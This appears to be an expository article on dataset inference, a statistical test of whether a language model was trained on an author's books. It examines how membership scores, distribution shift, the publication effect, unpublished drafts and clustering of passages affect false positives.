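# Held-out text for testing whether a language model was trained on an author's work

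## The test and the comparison text it needs

An author who suspects that a company trained a language model on their books usually cannot check. Most developers of commercial models keep their training data secret, and nobody can search the finished model for a title, since it consists only of numbers. The question matters in court, where more than one hundred pending lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright, most of them over training (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*).

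Dataset inference is a statistical test for cases where an author or publisher (the claimant) accuses a developer of training a model (the target model) on their published text (the suspect set). It compares the probabilities that the target model gives to the suspect set with those it gives to held-out text, which is similar text that had no part in its training. A consistent difference between the two counts as evidence that the model was trained on the suspect set. Most authors do not have any held-out text.

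### Why extraction settles only some cases

The most direct evidence that a model was trained on an author's work is that it reproduces the author's sentences. A tester prompts the model with a passage from the book and checks whether it continues with the exact words that follow. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, supplied 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and computed the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 90.89% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Both books were in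 Books3, a pirated collection on which Meta had trained the model. The results also varied greatly between models. Pythia 12B, a research model also trained on Books3, reached only 0.40% for *Harry Potter*. This measurement alone would have given Kadrey almost no evidence that Meta had trained Llama on his novel, although it had.

A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on a text. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, gives another example, from mathematics problems. Earlier researchers had found that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 54.6% of the problems in a well-known set when given the first 60% of each. A later model fine-tuned from it showed almost no recall of the same problems. Anand treats this as consistent with a missed detection but does not call it proof.

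A successful extraction can also mislead if the text is short or predictable. Anand gave seven models the first 80% of recent competition problems, and they completed 8.6% of them exactly. On the problems from 2026, which are newer than all seven models, the rate was still 6.2%. Many of these problems end in a stock request such as "Find m+n", and that was all the models had to supply. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports similar cases, such as a model completing a run of December dates and a list of US presidents after the researchers had filtered such sequences out of its training data.

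*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this inflates the count. The model OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages 7.54% of the time when the passages were in its training data, and 1.84% of the time for matched passages that were not. The paper proposes scoring each candidate against text that resembles it in source, format and length but that the model was not trained on. An extraction claim about short passages thus needs held-out text too. Long, distinctive passages are much safer evidence. The 2025 study of books tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained, and found nothing that counted as extraction except copyright notices and popular quotations. A statistical test is needed for *Sandman Slim*, but hardly for a novel that a model reproduces by the page.

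### Membership scores

Training can leave a trace too faint for recitation. A language model assigns a probability to every token given the tokens before it, and training raises those probabilities, on average, for the text in the training data. A membership score is a number computed from these probabilities that tends to differ between members, the pieces of text that were in the training data, and non-members. The simplest is the loss, the average surprise per token. For a passage $x$ of $N$ tokens it is

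$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A low loss on a text suggests that the model was trained on it. But a nursery rhyme or a legal notice has a low loss in any competent model, so loss alone can't distinguish text the model was trained on from text that is easy to predict.

Two other scores try to correct for this. Min-K% Prob averages the surprise over only the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. With K at 20, it scores a 200-token passage on its 40 most surprising tokens. These are mostly names and odd word choices, where prior exposure should make the most difference. The zlib ratio divides the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by the passage's size after compression with the standard program zlib. Repetitive text compresses well whether or not any model was trained on it, so the compressed size roughly measures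 difficulty independently of training. Other scores compare the passage with a slightly altered copy of itself, or compare the target model with a second model trained on other data.

None of these scores works well on a single passage. They are usually judged by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it, where 50% is guessing. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC close to 50% for Min-K% Prob on Wikipedia text that differed only in whether the model had been trained on it. On random subsets of a larger collection, the AUC ranged from 40% to 70%. No other score did consistently better across kinds of text. One reason is that a large model typically trains on most of its data only once, among trillions of tokens, so a single paragraph has very little effect on it.

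### Dataset inference, step by step

Maini and colleagues therefore tested whether a model was trained on a whole set of passages instead of a single one. A score that is right slightly more often than chance isn't useful for judging one paragraph, but its average over a thousand paragraphs can be quite precise. Their procedure requires the suspect set, the held-out text and access to the target model's loss. Companies may not offer that access to the public, so the researchers imagine a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, running the test.

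The tester randomly divides each set into two parts, A and B, and computes 52 membership scores for every text in the A parts. Many of these scores are close variants of one another. The tester then puts them on a common scale, adjusts extreme values, and fits a linear regression to predict which set a text came from (0 for the suspect set, 1 for the held-out set). The regression identifies the useful scores, which vary with the kind of text. Scores based on altered copies of a text mattered for general web pages, while perplexity mattered for pages that Reddit users had linked to.

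The tester next applies the fitted regression to the B parts, which gives each text a single number. With $\mu$ for the mean of these numbers, the null hypothesis and its alternative are

$$H_0:\ \mu(B_{\text{suspect}}) \ge \mu(B_{\text{held-out}}), \qquad H_1:\ \mu(B_{\text{suspect}}) < \mu(B_{\text{held-out}}).$$

A one-sided t-test compares the two means. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The split into A and B is essential because a regression with 52 inputs will always find some difference in the texts it was fitted to, even between two random groups, so a difference is evidence only if it recurs in fresh texts.

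One random split may be lucky, so the tester repeats the whole exercise with ten. The ten p-values are not independent, since the splits share texts, and Maini and colleagues combine them by a rule that they describe as typically conservative:

$$p_{\text{combined}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i).$$

Ten results of 0.01 combine to 0.096, just below the chosen threshold of 0.1. Ten results of 0.5, the average expected by chance, combine to 0.999.

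The regression learns whatever differences between the two sets show up in the scores, and the t-test confirms that those differences are real. Neither step measures membership directly, so whether the differences show that the developer trained on one of the sets depends entirely on the choice of held-out text.

### The result on the Pile

Maini and colleagues had nearly perfect held-out text for their experiment. It came from the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text that the research group EleutherAI built for training language models. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including books, patents, court opinions and web pages. Its developers set aside a validation set and a test set, each 0.1% of the data, chosen uniformly at random (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021, *The Pile*). The Pythia family of models was trained on the remainder, so the experimenters knew which texts were in the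 training data and that these had been separated from the held-out texts purely at random.

Maini and colleagues ran the test separately on 20 subsets of the Pile, with 1,000 texts per side. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the p-value was 0.01 for the biomedical articles of PubMed Central and below 0.001 for the other 19 subsets. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. Results were weaker for smaller models. They were also weaker for models trained on data without duplicate documents, probably because repeated text leaves a stronger trace.

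To look for false positives, meaning findings of training where there was none, they compared two halves of the validation data, which the model had not been trained on. The lowest p-value was 0.58, and all the others were 0.98 or more. These results are somewhat less reassuring than they look, because the combining rule pushes unremarkable results towards 1, and each half held only 500 texts, which makes a spurious difference harder to detect. The outcome also depended on how the experimenters treated extreme values. They settled on a treatment that gave no false positives, but three of the five alternatives they tried would have given them, with p-values of 0.05 or less for Books3 or for the patents.

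The 2024 result shows that a thousand texts can reveal the trace under ideal conditions. It does not show what happens when a claimant has to find the held-out text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) restates that the p-value is meaningful only if the model has not seen the comparison set and that set comes from the same distribution as the suspect set.

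### Four conditions inside one phrase

That requirement is usually called "independent and identically distributed", or IID. On the Pile, a random draw satisfied most of it at once. For an author's work, it covers four conditions, which can fail separately and in different directions.

The two sets must be exchangeable, meaning that if the model was trained on neither, swapping their labels should not change the probability of anything the tester observes. The test relies mainly on this condition because nobody can run the ideal experiment described in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024). In that experiment, the developer collects a training set that includes the author's text, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove the text before training. The false positive rate is the probability that the test wrongly identifies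 a model trained without the text as having been trained on it. Measuring this rate would require training many such models, at enormous cost and on data that outsiders do not have.

Measuring the model's behaviour on other unseen texts does not by itself establish how often a test will give a false positive. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that, by an accident of training, gets a loss of 0 in half of all models never trained on it and a loss of 1 in the rest, while every other unseen text always gets a loss of 1. A tester who treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of training will be wrong about half of these models, but would estimate an error rate of zero from the other texts. Exchangeability removes this difficulty. If the texts were assigned to the two sets at random, accidents of training are as likely to favour one set as the other, so the tester can compute how often a large gap would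 arise by chance.

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the held-out text and the text being tested that has nothing to do with training, such as topic or length. It breaks exchangeability and can produce a false positive, or hide real training if the held-out text is easier for the model to predict. Drafts tend to be less polished than what their author published, and later texts mention later events. Even random selection may not prevent a shift, since *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports one between randomly divided posts by a single blogger. One way to look for a shift is to check whether a text-only classifier can distinguish the two sets without using the target model.

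The held-out text must also be unseen. Under the strict definition in Cooper and colleagues' 2026 paper on extraction, the training data may contain neither the passage nor a near-duplicate of it, since a model learns much the same thing from a copy with different punctuation. Failing to meet this condition usually hurts the claimant. If the developer also trained on the held-out text, the gap between the two sets shrinks and the test misses training that took place. Gao and colleagues warn that some documents may recur across the Pile's own splits, which would, if anything, have slightly weakened the 2024 results. It is harder for an author to meet the condition, because they must keep the text off the internet for years and may then have to give it to an opponent in a lawsuit.

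The test is valid only if the work's publication has not influenced the model by any route other than training on the work itself. Zhang and colleagues call this indirect influence the causal effect of publishing, shortened here to publication effect. Suppose that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that the book could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. The two versions would be exchangeable, and a classifier given only the two manuscripts could not do better than chance at telling which was published. Now suppose that a developer removes every excerpt of the novel from its data and trains only on material such as Wikipedia. The model will still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the published name fills encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages. The test would then wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the novel.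 This problem was small on the Pile, because the training and validation texts both came from existing collections and were split at random. An author who compares published with unpublished work faces the full problem, which is worse for more famous works.

Finally, the t-test requires the scored passages to be independent of one another. Passages from one chapter share characters, setting and vocabulary, so they carry less information than the same number of independent passages, an effect known as clustering. Suppose 1,000 passages come from 20 chapters, 50 from each, and the scores within a chapter have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the average grows by a factor of $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$, so the 1,000 passages carry as much information as about 290 independent ones. If both sets have this structure, a single t-test that ignores it will give a p-value below 0.1 about 25%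 of the time when there is no real difference between the sets, instead of 10%. The division into A and B does not prevent this problem if passages from the same chapter land in both parts, because the regression can then fit features of particular chapters in A that also appear in B.

Even the Pile met this condition unevenly. The validation share of one subset, the self-published novels of BookCorpus2, comes to about twenty or thirty books, judging by the sizes that Gao and colleagues list. A sample of 1,000 validation texts from it must include many from the same book. Comparing two random halves of that sample would not expose the problem, because both halves would draw on the same few books. But the main result does not depend on such subsets. The p-value was also below 0.001 for Wikipedia, whose validation share contains thousands of short articles.

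### How small a shift is enough

Of these failures, a distribution shift is the easiest to underestimate, and a short calculation shows why. Assume that the other three conditions hold, that the model was trained on neither set, and that the suspect texts nevertheless score a little lower on average. Let $d$ be the gap in standard deviations and $n$ the number of passages per side in the final t-test. The expected value of the test statistic is

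$$t = d\,\sqrt{n/2}.$$

For $d = 0.1$ and $n = 1000$, the largest number that Maini and colleagues allow in the B parts, $t$ is about 2.24 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.013. A gap of 0.1 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 52.8%. Given one passage from each set, someone using only this score would correctly pick the suspect one about 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A little more editing or a slightly different mix of subjects could plausibly produce a gap this small.

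| Passages per side | Expected $t$ for a gap of 0.1 standard deviations | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 1.58 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.013 |
| 4,000 | 4.47 | 0.000004 |

These values assume a gap of exactly the expected size. The observed gap varies from sample to sample, and with 1,000 passages per side, a single t-test would give a p-value below the threshold of 0.1 in about 83% of cases. The rule for combining ten splits helps only a little. Ten p-values of 0.013 combine to about 0.12, just above the threshold, but if the gap were 0.11 standard deviations instead of 0.1, the combined value would be 0.07.

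The shift is hard to detect beforehand. An AUC estimated from 1,000 texts per side has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a text-only classifier whose true AUC is 52.8% will often score close enough to 50% to look like guessing. Larger samples would make the check more sensitive, but they would also make the dataset inference test more sensitive to the same shift. A claimant who responds to doubts by adding passages of the same kind will therefore become more certain of the wrong conclusion, as the last row of the table shows.

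## A writer's unpublished drafts

Most writers have text they never published. A novelist may write a chapter four times before the publisher prints one version, and a newspaper's files hold earlier versions of many of its articles. Maini and colleagues proposed using this material as the held-out text. In their example, the author gives about a hundred passages from a book, and others from private drafts, to a third party who runs the test. The developer could have obtained only the printed chapters, so a model trained on the book should respond differently to them than to the rejected versions.

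An unpublished draft matches the printed text more closely than another writer's book or the author's own later work can. It has the same author, subject and period, and usually the same characters and scenes. The author also doesn't need to have prepared anything before publication. Someone whose novel came out in 2015 can no longer hide a random string in it or withhold some of its chapters, but may still have the old drafts.

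Maini and colleagues describe the need for matching private text as the central limitation of dataset inference. They offer drafts as evidence that such text occurs naturally, but they tested only random splits of the Pile. No later study appears to have run the test on a writer's real drafts, so the case for and against using drafts rests on argument and a few related experiments.

### Printed text is chosen and edited

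The author and the editor choose which version to print because they think it is better, and then they improve it further. Zhang and colleagues object that a final article will differ from its drafts in quality, completeness and structure, so a model may predict the article better than the drafts even if it was trained on neither.

There is some evidence that correcting a text makes it more predictable to a language model. The *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019) collected corrections of misspellings and grammatical errors, and measured the text's perplexity under a small language model before and after each edit. On average, perplexity was lower after the edit.

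Revision by AI can have a much larger effect. For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), researchers had three AI models rewrite personal narratives and computed the perplexity of both versions with GPT-2. The originals averaged 22.8, while the rewrites averaged 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so training on the rewrites cannot explain their lower perplexity. The smallest of the three shifts was 0.19 standard deviations. If a book's passages shifted by that much, a comparison of 1,000 passages per side would have an expected $t$ of about 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.00001. An author who drafts a chapter by hand and polishes it with a chatbot could easily get a false positive.

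Editing can also make a text less predictable, because a good editor cuts clichés and replaces the obvious word with the exact one. If the tester looked only at the loss, the higher loss on the printed text could hide real training. But the regression in dataset inference can use a consistent difference in either direction, so editing that makes the text more or less predictable can lead to a finding of training. Editing hides real training only if its effect on the scores happens to offset the effect of training.

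How much unpublished text differs from the published work probably depends on why it stayed unpublished. An early version of a printed chapter covers the same events, but it is rougher and may contain notes, gaps and spelling mistakes. A rejected chapter may be as polished as the rest of the book if the author dropped it late, but it describes other events, and someone thought it was dull, repetitive or out of place. Passages that an editor cut from a nearly finished manuscript are the most promising, especially if the only reason was length, because they went through most of the same editing as the text around them. But even when cutting for length, editors remove digressions and background before plot. None of these sources is exchangeable with the printed text by design, so the author would have to argue that the remaining difference is too small to matter.

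Even a difference in file format can create a shift. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, inserted thousands of documents into the training data of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and held back a similar document for each. In one group of research papers, the inserted text came from LaTeX source files and the held-back text from PDFs. A control model trained on neither set distinguished the two with an AUC of 84%. When the researchers scored both sets in the same format, the AUC fell to 47% or 48%, close to chance. A word-processor manuscript and text copied from an e-book may differ similarly, for instance in their hyphens, quotation marks and page headers. This shift, at least, is easy to fix by converting both to one format before the test.

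### The overlap between draft and book

The closer a draft is to the printed chapter, the more sentences they share. A developer that trained on the book also trained on those sentences, so the draft is no longer unseen in the strict sense, which also rules out near-duplicates. Banaei and colleagues estimated that training on the LaTeX text of papers raised the probability of the PDF text of the same papers by about 35% as much as it raised the probability of the LaTeX text, with a confidence interval from 10% to 53%. Training on a book would presumably also raise the probability of a draft that shares most of its wording. The gap in probability between the book and the draft would then shrink, and the test would be more likely to miss real training.

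Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, found a related problem with AI-written rephrasings. They trained a model on one version of the questions in four benchmarks and kept other versions private. Standard dataset inference, with the private versions as held-out text, gave p-values between 0.30 and 0.46, so it failed to detect the training on any of the four. A paired test, which compares each published question with its own private versions, gave p-values below 0.001 on all four. Some questions are much harder to predict than others, whatever the model was trained on, and pairing removes this variation.

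An author could pair each printed paragraph with its earlier version in the same way. But Rastogi and colleagues produced all their versions by one process and chose at random which to release, whereas an author's two versions differ because someone revised one of them. Pairing makes the test more sensitive to that revision as well as to training. Restricting the comparison to the words that changed doesn't help, because unchanged sentences can't show a difference anyway and the changed ones are those the author or editor wanted to improve.

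The closest experiment to one with drafts used Wikipedia. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared article summaries from the end of 2016 with edited versions of the same summaries from 2024 or later. They assumed that the models had trained on the old versions and could not have trained on the new ones. They chose pairs that differed noticeably in wording but by no more than 20% in length. For four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA model, the loss distinguished old from new with an AUC of only 51% to 57%. On an older benchmark, which compares different articles from before 2017 and after 2023, the loss reached an AUC of 62% to 68%. This suggests that much of the apparent success on the older benchmark came from differences in topic.

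With a thousand passages per side, an AUC of 57% would still give a very low p-value, but it would be hard to tell whether training or years of editing had caused it. In the Wikipedia comparison, unlike an author's case, the earlier version is presumed to be in the training data. If later edits made the summaries more predictable, they would have hidden some of the effect of training, whereas the same kind of editing to an author's drafts would add to the apparent effect.

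Drafts also tend to come from only a few chapters, which makes clustering worse. With the correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, 100 passages from five chapters carry as much information as about 51 independent ones. Pairing removes the part of this correlation that comes from the chapter's subject, but not the part that comes from revision. If an editor rewrites one chapter heavily and leaves another almost alone, all the passages in the heavily edited chapter will shift together.

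### Drafts that other people have seen

Many drafts are less private than Maini and colleagues require. Writers publish early chapters on blogs, sell excerpts to magazines and send copies to reviewers, and researchers post preprints. If the developer collected such a draft, the test may again fail to detect that the model was trained on the author's work. Searching the web for distinctive sentences will find some of these copies, but not pages that have disappeared since the developer copied them.

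Training on a later version of a text can have a detectable effect even if the model has already trained on an earlier one. Banaei and colleagues also inserted edited versions of Wikipedia pages whose originals the model had already trained on. Training once on an edited page raised its average log-probability per token by 0.0179 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), compared with 0.0178 and 0.0182 for two groups of Wikipedia pages that were new to the model. A writer who once posted a draft may therefore still be able to detect training on a later version, but they need different held-out text to do so.

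The author also decides which drafts to hand over. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* warns that a dishonest claimant could produce a false accusation by supplying held-out text that differs from the published work. Drafts make this easy, since nobody else knows how many there are and a claimant only has to choose the roughest. An honest author might make the same choice, being surest that nobody has seen the roughest drafts. A third party could reduce this risk by asking for every surviving draft, with evidence of its date, and by fixing the rule for selecting passages before anyone queries the model.

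### When publication changes the rest of the web

An author could avoid all of these problems by writing two equally polished versions of a book, tossing a coin to decide which one to print, and keeping the other private. Zhang and colleagues argue that the test can still fail, and they consider this objection much more significant than the difference in quality.

Because of the publication effect, a model trained on the web without the book still depends on which version the author published. Other people quote that version, review it and write things inspired by it, and the model may be trained on what they write.

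The example of Harry Potter and Leo Osborne shows why choosing randomly between the versions does not help. Zhang and colleagues chose Leo Osborne as the alternative name because, according to UK statistics, Leo and Osborne are as common as Harry and Potter.

Let $H$ be the text with Harry Potter and $O$ the same text with Leo Osborne. Let $f_H$ be a model trained without the book in a world where Rowling published $H$, and $f_O$ a model trained without the book in a world where she published $O$. With $L(f, x)$ for the loss of model $f$ on text $x$, what other people wrote about the book in each world makes it very likely that

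$$L(f_H, H) < L(f_H, O) \quad\text{and}\quad L(f_O, O) < L(f_O, H).$$

The published version has the lower loss in both worlds, so the test wrongly indicates training in both. The random draw makes the two worlds equally likely, but it doesn't make the error rarer. A tester who relied on the draw would expect a model trained on neither version to give the published one the lower loss half the time, but it would do so almost every time. If the list had 100 equally likely names, the tester would put the chance that the published name gets the lowest loss at 1%, while the true chance would still be close to 100%. A random choice gives a valid error rate only if the model is independent of that choice.

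The right comparison is between $L(f_H, H)$ and $L(f_O, O)$, which shows how predictable each version would be if it had been published but the developer had left it out of the training data. If the two losses are similar, the low loss on "Harry Potter" is normal for a published book and is not evidence that the model was trained on it. But $f_O$ does not exist. To create it, someone would have to replace every mention of Harry Potter on the web with Leo Osborne, undo the book's influence on popular culture (including on how many parents named their sons Harry), and then train a large model on the result. For real drafts, which differ from the published version in more than a name, they would also have to know what readers would have written about a chapter that was never published.

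Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but, as Zhang and colleagues note, a model could learn to do this from Wikipedia pages and other writing about the books. A model trained on a review that quotes fifty words of a novel has trained on those fifty words, but a claimant could not use this to show that the developer ever had a copy of the novel.

### How far the replies go

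The publication effect is probably much smaller for an obscure novel with a dozen reviews than for Harry Potter, which is close to the worst case. However, nobody outside the company can count the pages about a book in a secret training set, and even little-known books have publisher's descriptions, sample chapters and entries in online shops. The trace of training is also likely to be fainter for an obscure book, because fewer copies of it circulate. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the trace for research papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.1593 for eight. The test depends on the size of the publication effect relative to this trace, and obscurity reduces both. Adding more passages doesn't separate the two, just as it doesn't remove a distribution shift.

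The claimant can also choose passages without distinctive names. An encyclopedia article about a novel is unlikely to help a model predict whether the sky in chapter nine is grey or pale. In most real drafts, the characters already have their final names, so articles about the book make both the draft and the printed version more predictable. The publication effect then depends mainly on what changed between the two. It should be small for a paragraph that the author only tightened, and larger if the draft had a different ending, since reviews and summaries describe the printed one. For a rejected chapter, web pages may help a model predict the characters, but they won't describe the events.

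Choosing neutral passages is the most useful reply, but it does not remove the effect. Readers quote memorable sentences that contain no names, and fans imitate an author's style and invented vocabulary. A name early in a passage can also make later words easier to predict, so the tester has to check the context as well as the words being scored. Somebody must decide which passages count as neutral before seeing the results, or the decision is worth little. The choice also does not correct for editing, which affects neutral passages, such as a description of the sky, as much as any others.

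A more technical reply is to use a second model, known not to contain the book, as a control. For each passage $x$, the tester computes how much more predictable it is to the target model than to the control,

$$g(x) = L(f_{\text{control}}, x) - L(f_{\text{target}}, x),$$

and asks whether $g$ is larger on average for the printed passages than for the drafts. If the printed text is simply better written, both models should find it easier to predict, and the difference should largely cancel. A control therefore answers much of the objection about editing, provided that polish helps both models by about the same amount.

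Banaei and colleagues show that a better control can reduce the number of documents a test needs. Their best control had the same training data as the target, in the same order, except for the inserted documents and the text they replaced. With it, the test needed 13 matched pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% level. With a control trained on the same data in a different order, it needed 14 pairs. With an earlier checkpoint of the model, saved before the final stage of training in which the researchers inserted the documents, it needed 87. These numbers come from a favourable laboratory case, with one small model and carefully matched documents, so they are not a guide to how many drafts an author would need.

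In the same experiment, research papers that neither model had trained on became more predictable to the target by 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that came from training on a particular paper. A likely reason is that the target had trained on many other inserted papers, and related text makes a document easier to predict. When the researchers compared 13 such papers with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. In the matched pairs, the shift cancelled on average because both papers came from the same field. This shift would not cancel between a draft and a printed chapter if the related text on the web is about the printed chapter.

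An older model can serve as a control, but it can't isolate the effect of training on a particular book. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on 34 O'Reilly Media books by asking them to pick the true paragraph from among paraphrases. On paywalled text, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54 and the smaller GPT-4o Mini 0.56, both near chance. These low scores suggest that the true paragraphs are not obvious to just any model. However, a model from before a book's publication has seen neither the book nor anything written about it, so if a newer model does better, the reason could be the book, the reviews or greater general ability.

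The control would isolate the book's effect only if it were trained on the same reviews, quotations and fan pages as the target, but not on the book itself. Banaei and colleagues could use such a closely matched control because OLMo's developer publishes the model's training data and the order in which it was used. Only the developer of a commercial model with secret training data could train such a control for that model.

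## Posts withheld at random: an experiment with one blogger

An author who is still writing can create held-out text that is better than old drafts. They finish and edit a batch of documents, randomly select some to keep private, and publish the rest. Because the selection is random and comes after the editing, nobody's judgement of quality determines which documents are withheld.

The draw makes the documents exchangeable by design. Suppose a blogger finishes ten posts and draws three to withhold. There are 120 possible sets of three, all equally likely. If the developer trained on none of the posts, and their publication did not affect the model in some other way, the model would have been the same whichever three the blogger drew. A tester can compute the gap in scores between published and withheld posts for the real draw and for the 119 others, and the chance that the real one has the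 largest gap is at most 1 in 120. Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule. If someone picks one item uniformly at random from a collection $\mathcal{X}$, and the model does not depend on the pick, then

$$\Pr[\text{the pick ranks among the } k \text{ most extreme}] \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

Here each item in $\mathcal{X}$ is one possible set of withheld posts. The rule applies to whole posts, not to passages within them, because the blogger drew posts rather than paragraphs, so all the paragraphs of a post are published or withheld together. A test that overlooks this can give badly wrong results.

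### The experiment

Zhao and colleagues, in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, simulated this situation with 1,400 posts by one public blogger, all in the same domain. They removed figures, tables, videos and links, and shuffled the posts so that groups drawn from them would not be separated by date or subject. They then fine-tuned Pythia 410M, a small model, on 450 of the posts in a single pass. From the remaining posts they formed a suspect set and a held-out set. The model had been trained on neither, so the correct result for this comparison was that the suspect set was not part of its training data.

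The blogger published all 1,400 posts after the release of the Pile, Pythia's original training data. The Pile therefore contained neither the posts nor anything other people wrote in response to them, so the publication effect could not have caused the test's result.

The researchers took between 5 and 25 passages from each post and ran Maini and colleagues' test on them. They concluded that the model had been trained on the text if the p-value was below 0.05. They also trained a text-only classifier, a two-layer GPT-2-style network, to distinguish the two groups.

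| Passages per post | AUC of the text-only classifier | p-value of the test | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.0% | 0.002 | False positive |
| 10 | 55.2% | below 0.001 | False positive |
| 15 | 53.2% | below 0.001 | False positive |
| 20 | 58.2% | below 0.001 | False positive |
| 25 | 58.6% | below 0.001 | False positive |

The test was wrong in all five settings. Even an author who had withheld posts at random would have falsely accused the developer. The researchers concluded that real held-out text is too hard to obtain, and then tried synthetic text for the same blogger.

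The five results all come from the same blogger and the same model, and apparently the same division of the posts, so they are not five independent failures. The paper does not report repeating the experiment with other random divisions, so its results cannot show how often the test would fail.

### Two explanations

Zhao and colleagues blame a distribution shift. Each post has its own subject and therefore its own vocabulary, so the two groups contain different words, and taking more passages from each post increases this difference. The classifier's AUC rises with the number of passages, though not steadily. The model's perplexity also differed between the two unseen groups, and the test could not distinguish this from the effect of training.

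However, a random draw cannot create a systematic difference between the groups. If most of the posts about travel land in one group, they were just as likely to land in the other. Significance tests are designed to allow for such chance imbalances. A test that treated each post as one unit would give a p-value below 0.05 in only about 5% of random divisions. The posts' different subjects therefore do not explain the failure unless something also prevented the test from allowing for them.

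Clustering could have done so. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and no one appears to have rerun the experiment to check it, so the case for it is an inference from how the test works. The t-test treats the passages as independent, although up to 25 of them come from one post. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, called the design effect. With $m$ passages per post and a correlation of $\rho$ between the scores of passages from the same post, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

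$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose each side has 40 posts with 25 passages each, and the correlation is 0.1. The factor is $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$, so the true standard error is $\sqrt{3.4} \approx 1.84$ times the one the t-test uses. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a gap of 1.645 of the t-test's standard errors. That is only 0.89 true standard errors, and chance alone produces a larger gap about 19% of the time. A p-value below 0.001 would occur about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%.

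Even with an error rate of 19%, five wrong results out of five would be unlikely. But the rate rises further if the tester divides passages rather than whole posts between A and B, because any accidental difference that the regression learns from A then also appears in B.

Medical researchers know this mistake well. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate it with four people and an algorithm that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and an algorithm tested on people it has not seen would be right about half the time. But if each person contributes ten recordings, and the researchers divide the recordings at random between training and testing, the algorithm can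 learn that anyone walking at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and so score 100% by recognising people.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in real data in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. They shuffled the diagnoses among people, giving all of one person's recordings the same diagnosis, so the classifier could learn nothing about the disease. When they randomly divided the voice recordings of 22 people between training and testing, the classifier still typically reached an AUC of 95%. Its AUC was no higher with the true diagnoses, so it had learned mainly to recognise voices.

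The regression in dataset inference is much cruder, since it uses only 52 scores per passage and not the words themselves, but it can still pick up an imbalance. Suppose A contains another 25 passages from each of the 40 posts per side in the example, and every score has the same correlation of 0.1 within a post. With a single score, a test at the 5% level would then give a false positive about 34% of the time. The rate would rise to almost 80% with five independent scores and about 95% with ten, because the regression fits whichever combination of scores shows the largest imbalance. If A and B contained different posts, the rate would stay at 19% regardless of the number of scores. Repeating the procedure with ten random splits into A and B does not help, because the same posts are on the suspect side every time.

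The paper does not report how the researchers divided the blog passages between A and B. Its appendix describes how they cut up documents from the Pile, but not the blog. However, the original procedure divides individual texts, and when Zhao and colleagues train a text generator in the same paper, they deliberately shuffle and divide passages instead of documents. A and B therefore probably contained passages from the same posts. The text-only classifier may also have been trained and tested on different passages from the same posts. If so, its AUC would be misleading too, because it could score above 50% by recognising the posts.

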